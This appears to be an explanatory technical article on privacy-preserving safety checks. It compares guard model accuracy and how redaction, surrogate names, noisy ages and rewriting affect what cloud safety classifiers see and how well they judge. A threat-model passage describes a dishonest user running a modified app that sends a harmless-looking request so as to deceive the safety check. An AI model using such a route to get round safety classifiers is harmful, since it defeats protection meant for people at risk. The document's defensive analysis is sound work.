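# Sending a cloud safety model less than the full request: redaction, summaries, split inference and encryption

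## Why would a device send a safety model less than the whole request?

Phones, laptops and browsers now run small language models. Chrome ships Google's Gemini Nano to summarise text locally, and Apple Intelligence runs its models on the device (*As We May Search*, 2026). Models of this kind have roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An assistant with a local model can answer many questions on the device and send the harder ones to a much larger model in a data centre.

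Safety checks can be divided in the same way. Before the assistant answers, some model has to judge whether the request is dangerous or the person typing it is in danger. The local model can do this privately, but it would probably make more mistakes than a larger model in the cloud. Using the cloud model requires the device to send it at least some information about the request.

The simplest option is to send the whole request as readable text. Ordinary network encryption protects that text from eavesdroppers but not from the company that receives it, which may log it, keep it, train on it or hand it over under a court order. The device could instead send the text with names removed, a summary, intermediate values from a neural network, or ciphertext. Each option limits what the company can learn, but may reduce accuracy or take longer. Results from other tasks only partly show how well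 a safety model would work with these inputs, because a detail that a coding assistant doesn't need may be the one that makes a request dangerous.

### What a safety model reads and returns

A safety model, which developers often call a guard, is a classifier or language model that judges whether a request or reply is harmful, or shows a person at risk. A typical example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its input contains a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue so far and the required output format. It outputs a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category, such as violence or the disclosure of personal data. Developers can use a guard as an input filter, which screens what users write, or as an output filter, which checks the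 assistant's reply before anyone reads it. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard used as both.

A safety model's policy defines what counts as harm, and general-purpose policies are poorly suited to messages from people who need help. Qwen3Guard's category for suicide and self-harm covers content that encourages self-harm or details methods. A teenager who writes that she is thinking of harming herself does neither, although a broader rule in the same policy, against queries that raise potentially harmful topics, may still catch her message. Guards for mental-health services focus on the person writing. The classifier in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) sorts each message into safe, self-harm or harm to others. *MindGuard* (2026) describes a guard that judges each user message using the whole preceding conversation, and shows a case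 that this guard flags but Llama Guard 3, Meta's general-purpose guard, lets through.

### What a larger model adds

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The unsafe prompts covered nine kinds of harm and ten ways of disguising an attack, the safe ones came from real chatbot conversations, and three large language models set the labels by majority vote. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags). Four families in the test have a version of 1 billion parameters or less and one of 8 billion:

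| Guard family | Small version | F1 on prompts (%) | F1 of the 8B version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 88.3 |

PolyGuard is probably the fairest comparison, since both versions share a base family and the same 1.91 million training examples, and the larger one scores almost eight points higher. The very large Llama Guard gap deserves less weight. A little over half of the prompts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every one would score about 70. The 1B model scores far below that, and the 8B model barely above it. YuFeng-XGuard shows no gap on prompts, but it does show one (76.6 against 84.3) when the same two models judge the reasoning that a chatbot writes before it answers.

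A guard model's size also affects how often it raises false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) reports a hardware developer's measurements, in which a guard with 4 billion parameters flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family flagged 20.0%.

Many results, however, show small guards doing about as well as much larger ones, or better. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 82.7 on harmful replies for a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, against 84.1 for the 8B Qwen3Guard, while the 27B ShieldGemma does worse than several much smaller models. Tan and colleagues' classifier has only 0.85 million parameters and roughly matches a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on Singaporean text, but its input is vectors that OpenAI's embedding model computes from the text, so the text still leaves the device.

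Indirect wording is one plausible reason why small guards miss more. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) distinguishes explicit statements of suicidal intent from implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me". Explicit statements contain telltale words, but recognizing an implicit one requires inferring intent from ordinary words, which is harder for a model that knows less about how people talk. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports that a lightweight specialist guard had an F1 of 0.99 on synthetic examples, but a recall of about 0.89 on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded cases.

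Larger models also miss many of these signals. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four general-purpose chat models caught on average 36.9% of explicit crisis signals and 13.8% of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 31.2% of the masked signals, and GPT-4o Mini, a low-cost model, caught 5.3%. The scores are provisional and were assigned by a language model, and newer systems have since replaced all four models, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current performance. Still, all four did worse on the masked signals. None of this evidence compares two sizes of the same guard model on messages from people in distress. The larger model's advantage on disclosures is inferred from tests on mostly hostile prompts, where it ranges from nothing to about eight points among the stronger model families.

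A phone cannot easily run the larger guard. Current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), they need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed and take seconds on an ordinary CPU.

### Two rules that pull apart

Systems that split work between device and cloud use a router, a small component that decides which model gets a request. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a router designed to protect private prompts, such as one from someone who has just tested positive for HIV and asks about a fever. Software on the device looks for named entities, gives each type a weight (a person's name weighs more than a nationality) and adds the weights into a risk score. If the prompt contains a first-person pronoun or a person's name, the software marks every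 entity in it for protection. Tokyo is therefore protected in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in. Low-risk prompts go to the cloud unchanged, moderately sensitive ones go with their entities scrambled, and the most sensitive stay on the device.

Safety routers send the worrying cases to a more capable model. The router in *SafeRoute* (2025) keeps easy cases with Llama Guard 3 1B and passes on those where the 8B version is likely to correct it. On one test set, the larger guard alone was only slightly better than the smaller one, with an F1 of 0.705 against 0.670, but a perfect router would have beaten both, because each guard gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar router in ChatGPT, which sends parts of conversations with signs of acute distress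 to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the start of this practice. Such messages are not rare. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites OpenAI's count that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week.

A disclosure of self-harm or abuse triggers both rules. It is highly private, so the privacy rule leaves it with the weaker judge, but the safety rule is meant for such messages.

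Two invented requests make the conflict concrete. In the first, a girl writes: "I'm 15. I've got my mum Dana Whitcombe's pills in front of me and I don't want to be here tomorrow." In the second, a man writes: "My ex, Laura Finch, has moved to 14 Alder Road. How can I find out when she's home alone?" Both contain a name and a first-person pronoun, so PRISM's rule would mark every entity in them for protection. The words that give the people away and the words that give the danger away overlap only in part:

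| Words | Would a privacy tool remove them? | Does the safety judgment need them? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana Whitcombe" | Yes | No |
| "I'm 15" | Some tools, as an age | Yes: she is a minor |
| "pills in front of me" | Some tools, as health information | Yes: she has the means at hand |
| "don't want to be here tomorrow" | Mostly not, but a tool that covers dates may take "tomorrow" | Yes: intent, and how soon |
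| "My ex" | Rarely | Yes: the relationship |
| "Laura Finch" | Yes | Only the fact that he means one particular woman |
| "moved to 14 Alder Road" | The address, yes | Only the fact that he has her new address |
| "when she's home alone" | No | Yes: this is what he is after |

The last column is an interpretation of the two messages, not a measurement. On that reading, removing the name from the girl's message loses nothing, but removing the age loses a great deal. In the man's request, the way the name is removed matters. Replacing it with a typed placeholder such as PERSON_1 still shows that he has a particular woman in mind, whereas deleting it might leave something close to a general question about when people are at home.

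The appropriate action after the verdict also differs. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a policy in which staff review conversations from users who plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. A judge can recognise the man's request as dangerous without knowing who Laura Finch is, but someone would need to know that to warn her.

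### What to measure

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) lists protection, performance and efficiency as the measurable properties of any tool that shields prompts. For a safety check, these correspond to what the server learns, how accurate the verdict remains, and how many resources the check uses.

For text, the usual measure of what the server learns is the leak rate, the share of labelled sensitive items that still appear in what the device sends. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) counts an exact leak when an item is sent word for word and a partial leak when at least four consecutive characters of it are sent. The measure misses anything that nobody labelled. Removing "Dana Whitcombe" from the girl's message brings the leak rate for names to zero, but the message still reveals that a 15-year-old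 has pills in front of her. For vectors, which contain no words, a better measure is how much of the text an attacker can reconstruct. *LLM-Redactor* also leaves out of its scope the fact that a request was made. That fact matters more in safety than elsewhere because, if a device consults the cloud only when its local model flags a concern, the arrival of a message already reveals that something was flagged.

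The second quantity is agreement with the verdict on the full text. Write x for the request, r(x) for the reduced input and f for the safety model. Then

- missed cases = the share of requests with f(x) = unsafe for which f(r(x)) = safe;
- false alarms = the share of requests with f(x) = safe for which f(r(x)) = unsafe.

Comparing f's verdicts on the full and reduced text isolates the damage that the reduction does. It does not show whether either verdict is right, because f also makes mistakes on the full text. Studies with human or model-made labels usually report errors against those labels instead. Missed risks and false alarms need separate figures, not a single F1 score, because they harm different people and occur on very different scales. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reports a mental-health classifier that caught 88% of risky prompts (sensitivity 0.88)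 and passed 98% of safe ones (specificity 0.98) on one public test. If one message in a thousand is a disclosure, a classifier with those rates would catch 88 of the 100 disclosures in 100,000 messages, miss 12, and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

Latency and compute are the third quantity, and their baseline is low. *Exstill* puts the time for a short verdict on one current data-centre chip at 39.0 milliseconds for a 4-billion-parameter guard and 26.8 milliseconds for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, before any network delay. A long reply may need several such checks. Preparing the reduced input on the device adds to this baseline, as does any extra work the server does to judge it.

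### Who may misbehave

Privacy research usually aims to protect users' data from the server that receives it. Agyemang and colleagues assume a cloud company that is curious but not actively malicious. It logs requests, may keep them and may face a subpoena, but it does not single out a particular user. Cryptographers call such a server honest-but-curious, meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a server that breaks the protocol calls for stronger defences.

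The same research tends to treat the device as trusted. Agyemang and colleagues place the user, the laptop and the local model inside the trust boundary, which is reasonable when the only secrets are the user's own. A safety check can't rely on the device in this way, because the user may want to deceive it. The man who wants to know when Laura Finch is alone has good reason to run a modified app that reports a harmless question about neighbours, and the less the server receives, the harder the deception is to detect. A dishonest client is therefore the second threat, and a technique that works well against a curious server may offer little protection against it.

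### Four ways of sending less

Redaction deletes identifying spans from the text, or replaces them with placeholders, before the device sends it. Abstraction replaces the text with a more general rewording, a summary, or a set of risk features such as "self-harm, high severity, minor involved". Split inference runs a network's first layers on the device and sends their activations, the vectors of numbers passed between layers, to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute a verdict on data it cannot read. An enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that blocks access by the server's operator, differs from these methods because it receives the full text.

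## How does local redaction work, and what still gets through?

A redaction tool has to find the identifying spans in a request and choose a replacement for each. If the reply contains one of these replacements, the tool restores the original before the user sees the reply.

### Finding the spans

Most tools begin with pattern rules, which describe the shape of a string. For example, an email address is some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Some rules also check the content. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that accepts a 16-digit string as a card number only if it passes the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic test that real card numbers are designed to pass. This stops the tool from mistaking a parcel's tracking code for a card number.

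Names follow no fixed pattern, so the next stage is named-entity recognition. A small neural network uses context to label each word as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction toolkit, combines pattern rules with a recogniser from the spaCy language library. GLiNER, another open recogniser, takes the list of labels as part of its input, so a developer can add "medication" or "school" without retraining the model.

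Jathanna measured what each stage contributes on 1,060 queries. Pattern rules alone found 48.7% of the labelled items, and adding spaCy increased this to 95.1%. A second recogniser with 66 million parameters, which rechecks doubtful cases and looks for missed ones, raised it to 96.6%. The rates would probably be lower on real messages, because Claude Sonnet generated the queries and Jathanna tuned the confidence thresholds on the same data.

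OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses a single model to find all the private details in a text. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model has 1.5 billion parameters, of which about 50 million are active at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a browser. It labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass, then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels so that each labeled span has a clean start and end. The eight labels cover people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Changing this list requires further training, which GLiNER doesn't need.

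On a public benchmark of synthetic text, the filter found 98% of the labelled tokens. It did much worse on OpenAI's own stress tests. It found 86.3% of items when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the item, 70.5% when the phrase came after, and 58.4% when there was no such phrase. It found at most 41.4% of addresses in any of these versions. It also found only 63.1% of items with odd spacing and 67.4% of those with digits written as words. A hurried message typed on a phone may look more like these tests than like the benchmark.

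None of the eight labels covers ages or health, and OpenAI trained the filter to leave context that doesn't point strongly to one person. It would presumably remove "Dana Whitcombe" from the 15-year-old's message in the previous section but leave the age, the pills and the intent. Presidio might also remove "tomorrow", because its date recogniser flags all kinds of dates. In Jathanna's test, only 51% of the spans that recogniser flagged were dates of birth.

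Rules and recognisers can do little about a phrase like "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor", because removing the company's name still leaves a description that colleagues would recognise. A tool can add a local language model for such cases. Agyemang and colleagues have a 3-billion-parameter model rewrite the prompt after redaction, and reject the rewrite if it keeps fewer than 70% of the prompt's key technical terms. The model sometimes invented details or dropped ones that mattered. The check on technical terms suits coding questions, but it would not detect a rewrite that made "I don't want to be here tomorrow" vaguer.

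### What goes in their place

The tool can delete a span, swap in a typed placeholder, or invent a realistic substitute, which Jathanna calls a surrogate. The man's request about his ex shows the difference:

| Method | What the server receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "My ex has moved. How can I find out when she's home alone?" |
| Placeholder | "My ex, PERSON_1, has moved to ADDRESS_1. How can I find out when she's home alone?" |
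| Surrogate | "My ex, Karen Doyle, has moved to 52 Mill Lane. How can I find out when she's home alone?" |

Deletion hides the most, including the fact that he has her new address. A placeholder keeps that fact, and if the tool gives every mention of Laura Finch the same label, the server can also link two sentences about her. The surrogate version reads like an ordinary message, so a safety model trained on ordinary messages might handle it better, though none of these redaction studies tested one.

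Jathanna argues that surrogates are better than placeholders for both usefulness and privacy. The evidence for usefulness is BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors a language model assigns to their words. Queries with surrogates scored 94.9% similarity to the originals, compared with 81.6% for Presidio's placeholders. Any plausible fake name would score about as high, since names resemble each other more than they resemble bracketed labels, and the score doesn't show that the answers were better.

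The privacy evidence is thinner. Jathanna asked Claude Haiku to recover the hidden values from 100 altered queries. It recovered none of 196 values from the surrogate versions and three (a person's name and two places) from the placeholder versions, a difference that could easily be chance. A surrogate contains no information about the value it replaced, as Jathanna points out, but the surrounding text may still reveal that value.

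Surrogates can also mislead reviewers in a way that placeholders don't. A reviewer who reads "Karen Doyle, 52 Mill Lane" can't tell that the name and address are invented, and might try to warn a stranger. Dates of birth are even riskier. If the girl had given hers instead of her age, a random replacement could have made her appear to be forty.

To restore the original values, the device needs a reverse map, a list that pairs each replacement with what it replaced. Agyemang and colleagues keep the map in memory for one request and then discard it. If the program crashes, the user gets a reply full of placeholders, but the researchers prefer that to leaving a list of secrets on the disk. Jathanna's tool stores the map in an encrypted file for each conversation, because a chat may go on for days. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real values for the user and one with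 only surrogates for the server. Without the second copy, a follow-up question would send the server the earlier messages with the real names restored.

Restoring values can introduce errors. A model may shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", and a tool that then replaced every "Ashley" would also change a mention of Ashley County. A safety check mostly avoids this problem. If the server returns only a verdict such as "unsafe, self-harm", there are no names to restore, and the device can delete the map as soon as it has sent the text.

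### Encrypting names and adding noise to ages

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) replace the map with a secret key in *Prϵϵmpt*, a tool they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The tool sorts sensitive items into two groups. They assume that the cloud model needs only the format of names, card numbers and phone numbers, but needs approximate numbers for ages, salaries and medical values.

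The first group gets format-preserving encryption, which turns a value into another value of the same kind. A 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number, and a name becomes another name. Anyone with the key can reverse the change, so the device stores nothing about individual requests. But the encryption is deterministic, and each user keeps one key. If a girl mentions her mother by name in March and again in June, the server receives the same false name both times. The false name hides who the mother is but still shows that the two messages concern the same person.

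The second group gets noise, and differential privacy determines how much. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised procedure can reveal about its input. It requires that no output be much more likely under one input than under another, so that someone who sees the output can't confidently infer the input. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

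In its ordinary form the limit is the same for every pair of inputs, so a strict setting would make a 15-year-old hard to tell from a 75-year-old. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use metric differential privacy, in which the limit loosens as two values move apart. For true values x and x′ and any output y:

Pr[y | x] ≤ e^(ε·|x − x′|) × Pr[y | x′]

At ε = 1, any given output is at most 2.7 times as likely for a 15-year-old as for a 16-year-old. For a 15-year-old and a 45-year-old, the limit is e^30, which provides no practical protection. The noise hides the user's exact age, but the server may still learn that the user is young.

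To produce the noisy value, the tool picks a number i at random from the allowed range, with a probability that shrinks as i gets further from the true value x:

Pr[i] = e^(−ε·|x − i|/2) ÷ (the sum of e^(−ε·|x − j|/2) over every allowed value j)

The formula gives the following probabilities for the girl who writes "I'm 15", with an allowed range of 1 to 100. The last column gives them for a 17-year-old.

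| ε | 15 stays 15 | 15 becomes 18 or more | 17 becomes 18 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 26.9% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 13.9% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 3.6% | 26.9% |

At ε = 1, about one 15-year-old in seven would appear to the safety model as an adult. The noise grows if the message contains more numbers, because the tool divides ε among them. In "I'm 15 and my stepdad is 42", each age gets ε = 0.5, which raises the girl's chance of appearing as an adult to 27%. The tool applies the full ε to each new request, so a girl who gives her age in ten messages would send ten different noisy numbers, and their average would be close to 15.

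Roy Chowdhury and colleagues expect their method to work where a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the answer. In an example from their slides, a man of 50 who earns $500,000 asks about retirement. The cloud model sees a man of 48 who earns $485,000, and the advice is much the same. Under a safety policy with a special rule for minors, a small change can alter the answer, because moving from 17 to 18 changes which rule applies. Sending "under 18" instead of the exact age would reveal less and keep the information needed to apply the rule.

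The tool did well on the tasks it was built for. With the tool, translations of prompts containing names scored 0.278 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.287 for the original prompts. Answers to questions that involved finding or comparing values were all correct. On questions about financial reports, the median error was 7.8% at ε = 0.5 and 2.4% at ε = 2. None of these tasks involved judging whether someone was in danger.

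The formal guarantee is also limited. It assumes that the entity recogniser finds everything, and any name it misses goes to the server as typed. The recogniser with the best scores in the slides has 7 billion parameters, more than a phone's local model usually has. The theorem for the whole system limits an attacker's advantage in telling two prompts apart to at most e^(lε) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between the hidden numbers. The advantage can never exceed 1, and e^(lε) is never below 1, so the bound as printed guarantees nothing. The limit on each separate number still holds.

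Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' tool also doesn't cover information revealed by context, and they give the example of a user's mental health details in a chatbot conversation. After the tool runs, the girl's message might read: "I'm 16. I've got my mum Helen Marsh's pills in front of me and I don't want to be here tomorrow." Her disclosure is still there, which helps the safety check but doesn't protect her privacy.

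### How much gets through

*LLM-Redactor* reports the broadest leak measurements. Agyemang and colleagues filled in templates to make 1,300 synthetic prompts and labelled 4,014 sensitive spans in them. The prompts form four sets: ordinary prose with personal details, configuration files with passwords and keys, prose that identifies people without the usual markers, and company code. The table gives combined leak rates, which count exact and partial leaks, with the exact rate in brackets where the paper's tables include it.

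| Prompt set | Prompts (labelled spans) | Pattern rules | Rules and entity recognition | With rephrasing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 500 (1,946) | 81.2% | 15.3% (7.0%) | 13.9% (6.8%) |
| Secrets | 300 (730) | 52.1% | 31.8% (16.2%) | 31.6% (21.4%) |
| Implicit identity | 200 (220) | 100% | 95.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% (16.4%) |
| Company code | 300 (1,118) | 90.5% | 58.5% (42.8%) | 55.8% (30.1%) |

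Entity recognition makes by far the largest difference on personal details, the set most like messages to an assistant. Rephrasing adds little on that set. On secrets and implicit identity, it raised the exact leak rate, which is odd because it works on text that is already redacted. Differences of a few points between the last two columns may be noise.

The remaining leaks are mostly of a few types. With entity recognition on, no emails, phone numbers or social security numbers got through in the personal-details set, but 6.0% of addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisation names did. Employee numbers leaked in about 80% of cases, and none leaked once Agyemang and colleagues wrote a pattern rule for them. A rule like that works for identifiers whose format the developer knows in advance, which isn't true of names.

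Agyemang and colleagues found a high miss rate, one name in eight, using Presidio with spaCy's small English model. Better tools seem to miss fewer names. In Jathanna's test, Presidio with the large model missed 5.6% of names and SurrogateShield missed 1.3%. The two studies used different prompts, so model size may not explain the whole difference between the Presidio results. Both studies used invented people, and OpenAI warns that its own filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions.

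Implicit identity needs a different measure, because a label such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor" counts as a partial leak if a few common words survive. Agyemang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to judge whether the outgoing text for 20 of these prompts still identified the person or organisation in the labelled description. It did for 95% of the unaltered prompts, 95% after redaction and 100% after rephrasing, so redaction had no measurable effect.

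The test probably overstates what a stranger could work out, because the judge was given the description and only had to decide whether the text still matched it. "A senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor" matches well, but it fits many people. A server with other information about the user could work out more than a stranger, so the result is a reasonable indication of the risk in that case. With only twenty prompts and one small judge, the test gives a rough estimate of the rate.

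Combinations of harmless details cause a similar problem. Jathanna cites an estimate by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. SurrogateShield warns the user about ten such combinations and replaces the fields in them. Jathanna gives the example of "I am the only radiologist at" a named regional hospital, which the tool has no rule for. Many disclosures of abuse or self-harm depend on such details, for example a family situation or something that happened at school.

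### What redaction costs

Redaction with entity recognition is fast. In Agyemang and colleagues' measurements, it took a median of 14 to 28 milliseconds, depending on the prompt set. Jathanna reports 26 milliseconds for SurrogateShield on a laptop with Apple's M2 Pro chip, about as long as a small guard model takes to return a verdict on a data-centre chip. Rephrasing was slower, at 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, because the local model has to write out the whole prompt again. Users would notice that delay before every cloud safety check, and a phone would probably take longer than either test machine.

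Redaction also lowers the quality of replies. Agyemang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, answer the original and redacted versions of 50 prompts with personal details, then pick the better reply. It picked the reply to the original 78% of the time. On prompts with secrets the figure was 80%, and a different judge model picked the original in 75% of 20 cases. They describe the loss as modest. A preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred reply was, but it would be near 50% if redaction made no difference. The comparison covers only helpful answers, not safety verdicts.

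The paper also reports a leak rate of zero for split inference, homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation (which divides the data among several servers), but Agyemang and colleagues built these only as stand-ins with simulated timing. Their split-inference client sent random numbers in place of real activations, so the result doesn't show whether a server could reconstruct the text. The paper's prose and tables also disagree in places, and the tables are more reliable. One caption says redaction with rephrasing had the lowest leak rate on every prompt set, which the table contradicts, and the text puts the delay from rephrasing at about one second, which also doesn't match the tables.

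### Recognising the writer from what is left

Removing a user's name does little to hide their identity if the server can already link the message to their account. For a signed-in user, redaction mainly protects other people mentioned in the message, such as Dana Whitcombe and Laura Finch. To hide the user as well, the device has to send the text anonymously, for example through a proxy that removes the network address and account details.

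Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider can identify a writer from the text alone. In their scenario, the provider holds old conversations under users' real identities and receives new ones through an anonymous proxy. They used real conversations from WildChat (about 172,500 general chatbot conversations from 25,000 users) and SWE-Chat (about 4,000 conversations between 146 developers and coding agents). The simplest attack turns each conversation into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and attributes an anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar old one.

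When the attack was set to wrongly match at most 10% of users with no earlier history, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of SWE-Chat users with a history and up to 10% of such WildChat users. Random guessing stayed below 5% on SWE-Chat and 1% on WildChat. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people, and developers who return to the same project are easy to match. WildChat is closer to everyday assistant use.

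Pham and colleagues then repeated the attack on scrubbed text. One of the scrubbers, from the anonymous chatbot service OpenAnonymity, uses a 120-billion-parameter model to replace names, organisations, places and projects with placeholders, and to smooth out personal habits such as emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitals. The scrubbed conversations kept almost everything the user asked for, and a judge model scored them above 4.7 out of 5 on average for preserving content. The scrubbing had a negligible effect on how many users the attack identified, because the embeddings mostly capture subject matter, which was still there. The measure also counts a user as identified if even one of their conversations is recognised, which is a hard test for any defence.

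The publishers of both collections had already filtered out the personal details they could detect, so even the unscrubbed text was partly redacted. The result therefore covers only the details that remained, and it doesn't show that removing names is useless. WildChat's publishers had also removed harmful and toxic conversations from the version used here, so the study provides little evidence about how recognisable a message about self-harm or violence would be.

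Heavier noise didn't solve the problem either. Pham and colleagues tried a differentially private rewriter that replaces each word with a random draw from a language model's suggestions. On SWE-Chat, the attack still identified 40 to 50% of users, and the judge rated more than half of the rewritten conversations unusable.

The attack generally worked better on longer conversations, which give it more to match. A device could limit the risk by sending only the message that needs judging, but guards such as the one in *MindGuard* also use the earlier messages.

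## Does a safety model still judge correctly when details are removed?

The most direct evidence on how redaction affects a safety model's judgment comes from hate speech detection, where removing names and contact details lowered a classifier's performance by zero to five percentage points. However, the researchers had retrained that classifier on redacted text. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a current guard model on redacted prompts, so the effect on most kinds of harm can only be inferred.

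### Hate speech without the names

For *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (HSD stands for hate speech detection), Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) built three sets of posts with labels for both hate speech and author. Two sets come from Reddit. One has 1,154 comments by 25 users, and the other has 1,795 by 50 users. The third has 6,792 tweets by ten users, three of whom wrote 97% of them. About 30% of the posts in each set are hate speech.

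They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model much smaller than most current guards, to detect the hateful posts, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. Then they ran seven privacy tools over the posts, trained a new classifier on each altered version, and tested it on posts altered the same way. Presidio, GLiNER and OpenAI's Privacy Filter remove entities. SanText, DP-MLM and DP-BART use differentially private noise to replace words or rewrite the text. RUPTA uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite each post, with separate steps that check privacy and usefulness.

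| Version of the posts | F1, Reddit, 25 users (%) | F1, Reddit, 50 users (%) | F1, Twitter, 10 users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Presidio, placeholders | 90.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| GLiNER, placeholders | 87.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Privacy Filter, placeholders | 89.0 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| RUPTA | 80.7 | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 25 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| SanText, ε = 0.5 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 69.7 |
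| DP-BART, ε = 1000 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| Always answering "not hate" | 68.4 | 70.8 | 70.0 |

The last row is simple arithmetic. The study uses micro-F1, which for a yes-or-no label is the same as accuracy, so a classifier that never flags anything scores the share of harmless posts. DP-BART's scores are within about two points of that on all three sets, and SanText's are on two of them. At these settings the noise destroyed nearly everything the classifier could have used. (The paper's results table labels the DP-MLM row above as DP-BART, but the described settings show that it must be DP-MLM. The ε values aren't comparable between tools.)

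Removing entities lowered accuracy far less. On Reddit, Presidio and the Privacy Filter made no measurable difference, and GLiNER lowered accuracy by about two points. On Twitter, all three lowered it by 3 to 5 points, so the classifier made 12 to 14 errors per 100 tweets instead of 9. Deleting the entities worked about as well as replacing them with placeholders.

Redaction did so little harm on the Reddit data partly because of how the comments were labeled. Meisenbacher and colleagues note that only comments matching a keyword search counted as hate speech, and a tool that removes names leaves slurs in place. The Reddit test sets are also small, at roughly 230 and 360 comments, so the slight gains under Presidio are probably due to chance.

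Some of the Twitter loss may have occurred because removing identifying details made authors harder to recognise. On the original tweets, the author's identity accounted for 61% of the variation in the classifier's confidence, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned who posts hateful tweets. A guard that judges messages from authors it has not seen before cannot rely on this, so it might lose less.

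A stable F1 score can also hide a change in the type of error. Meisenbacher and colleagues don't report missed hate speech and false alarms separately, but they report how much the false-alarm rate varies between commenters. On the smaller Reddit set, this spread fell from 0.11 to 0.00 after entity removal. Because each commenter had so few harmless comments, this probably means that false alarms had almost disappeared. Nearly all the remaining errors would then be missed hate speech, and the model would have missed about a third of the hateful comments. The 0.00 might instead be a calculation error.

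### Keeping only the words that matter

Ordinary redaction removes what looks private and keeps everything else. Meisenbacher and colleagues also tried the reverse with their own method, AgnoSpeech, which keeps the words that matter most to the verdict. It has three stages:

1. It removes direct identifiers. The fast version uses pattern rules, and the heavier version adds Presidio.
2. It scores each remaining word by its importance for detecting hate speech, keeps the top 60% and drops the rest. The fast version takes the scores from a simple word-based classifier. The heavier version deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes.
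3. It puts some of the dropped words back at random, which makes the text easier to read.

The table gives F1 scores after each stage, for the fast version and then the heavier one.

| After stage | Reddit, 25 users (%) | Reddit, 50 users (%) | Twitter, 10 users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiers removed | 90.2 / 81.4 | 86.6 / 81.5 | 88.7 / 86.9 |
| 2. 60% of words kept | 89.6 / 87.3 | 87.4 / 84.9 | 78.7 / 83.9 |
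| 3. Some words restored | 88.7 / 89.3 | 88.4 / 86.8 | 86.1 / 85.6 |

On Reddit, dropping 40% of the words had almost no effect on accuracy. The paper doesn't explain why the first row shows only 81.4% when Presidio alone scored about 90% on the same comments. The method also takes little compute. The fast version took 0.45 milliseconds per post on two ordinary processor cores, and the heavier one took 7.5 milliseconds on a graphics card. Setup took about 4 seconds for the fast version and 34 for the heavier one.

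The results were worse on Twitter. The word scores came from Reddit, and when the fast version applied them to tweets, F1 fell from 91.0% to 78.7%. Always answering "not hate" would score 70%, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over that baseline. Random restoration recovered much of the loss, presumably because it brought back words that were wrongly scored as unimportant on Reddit data.

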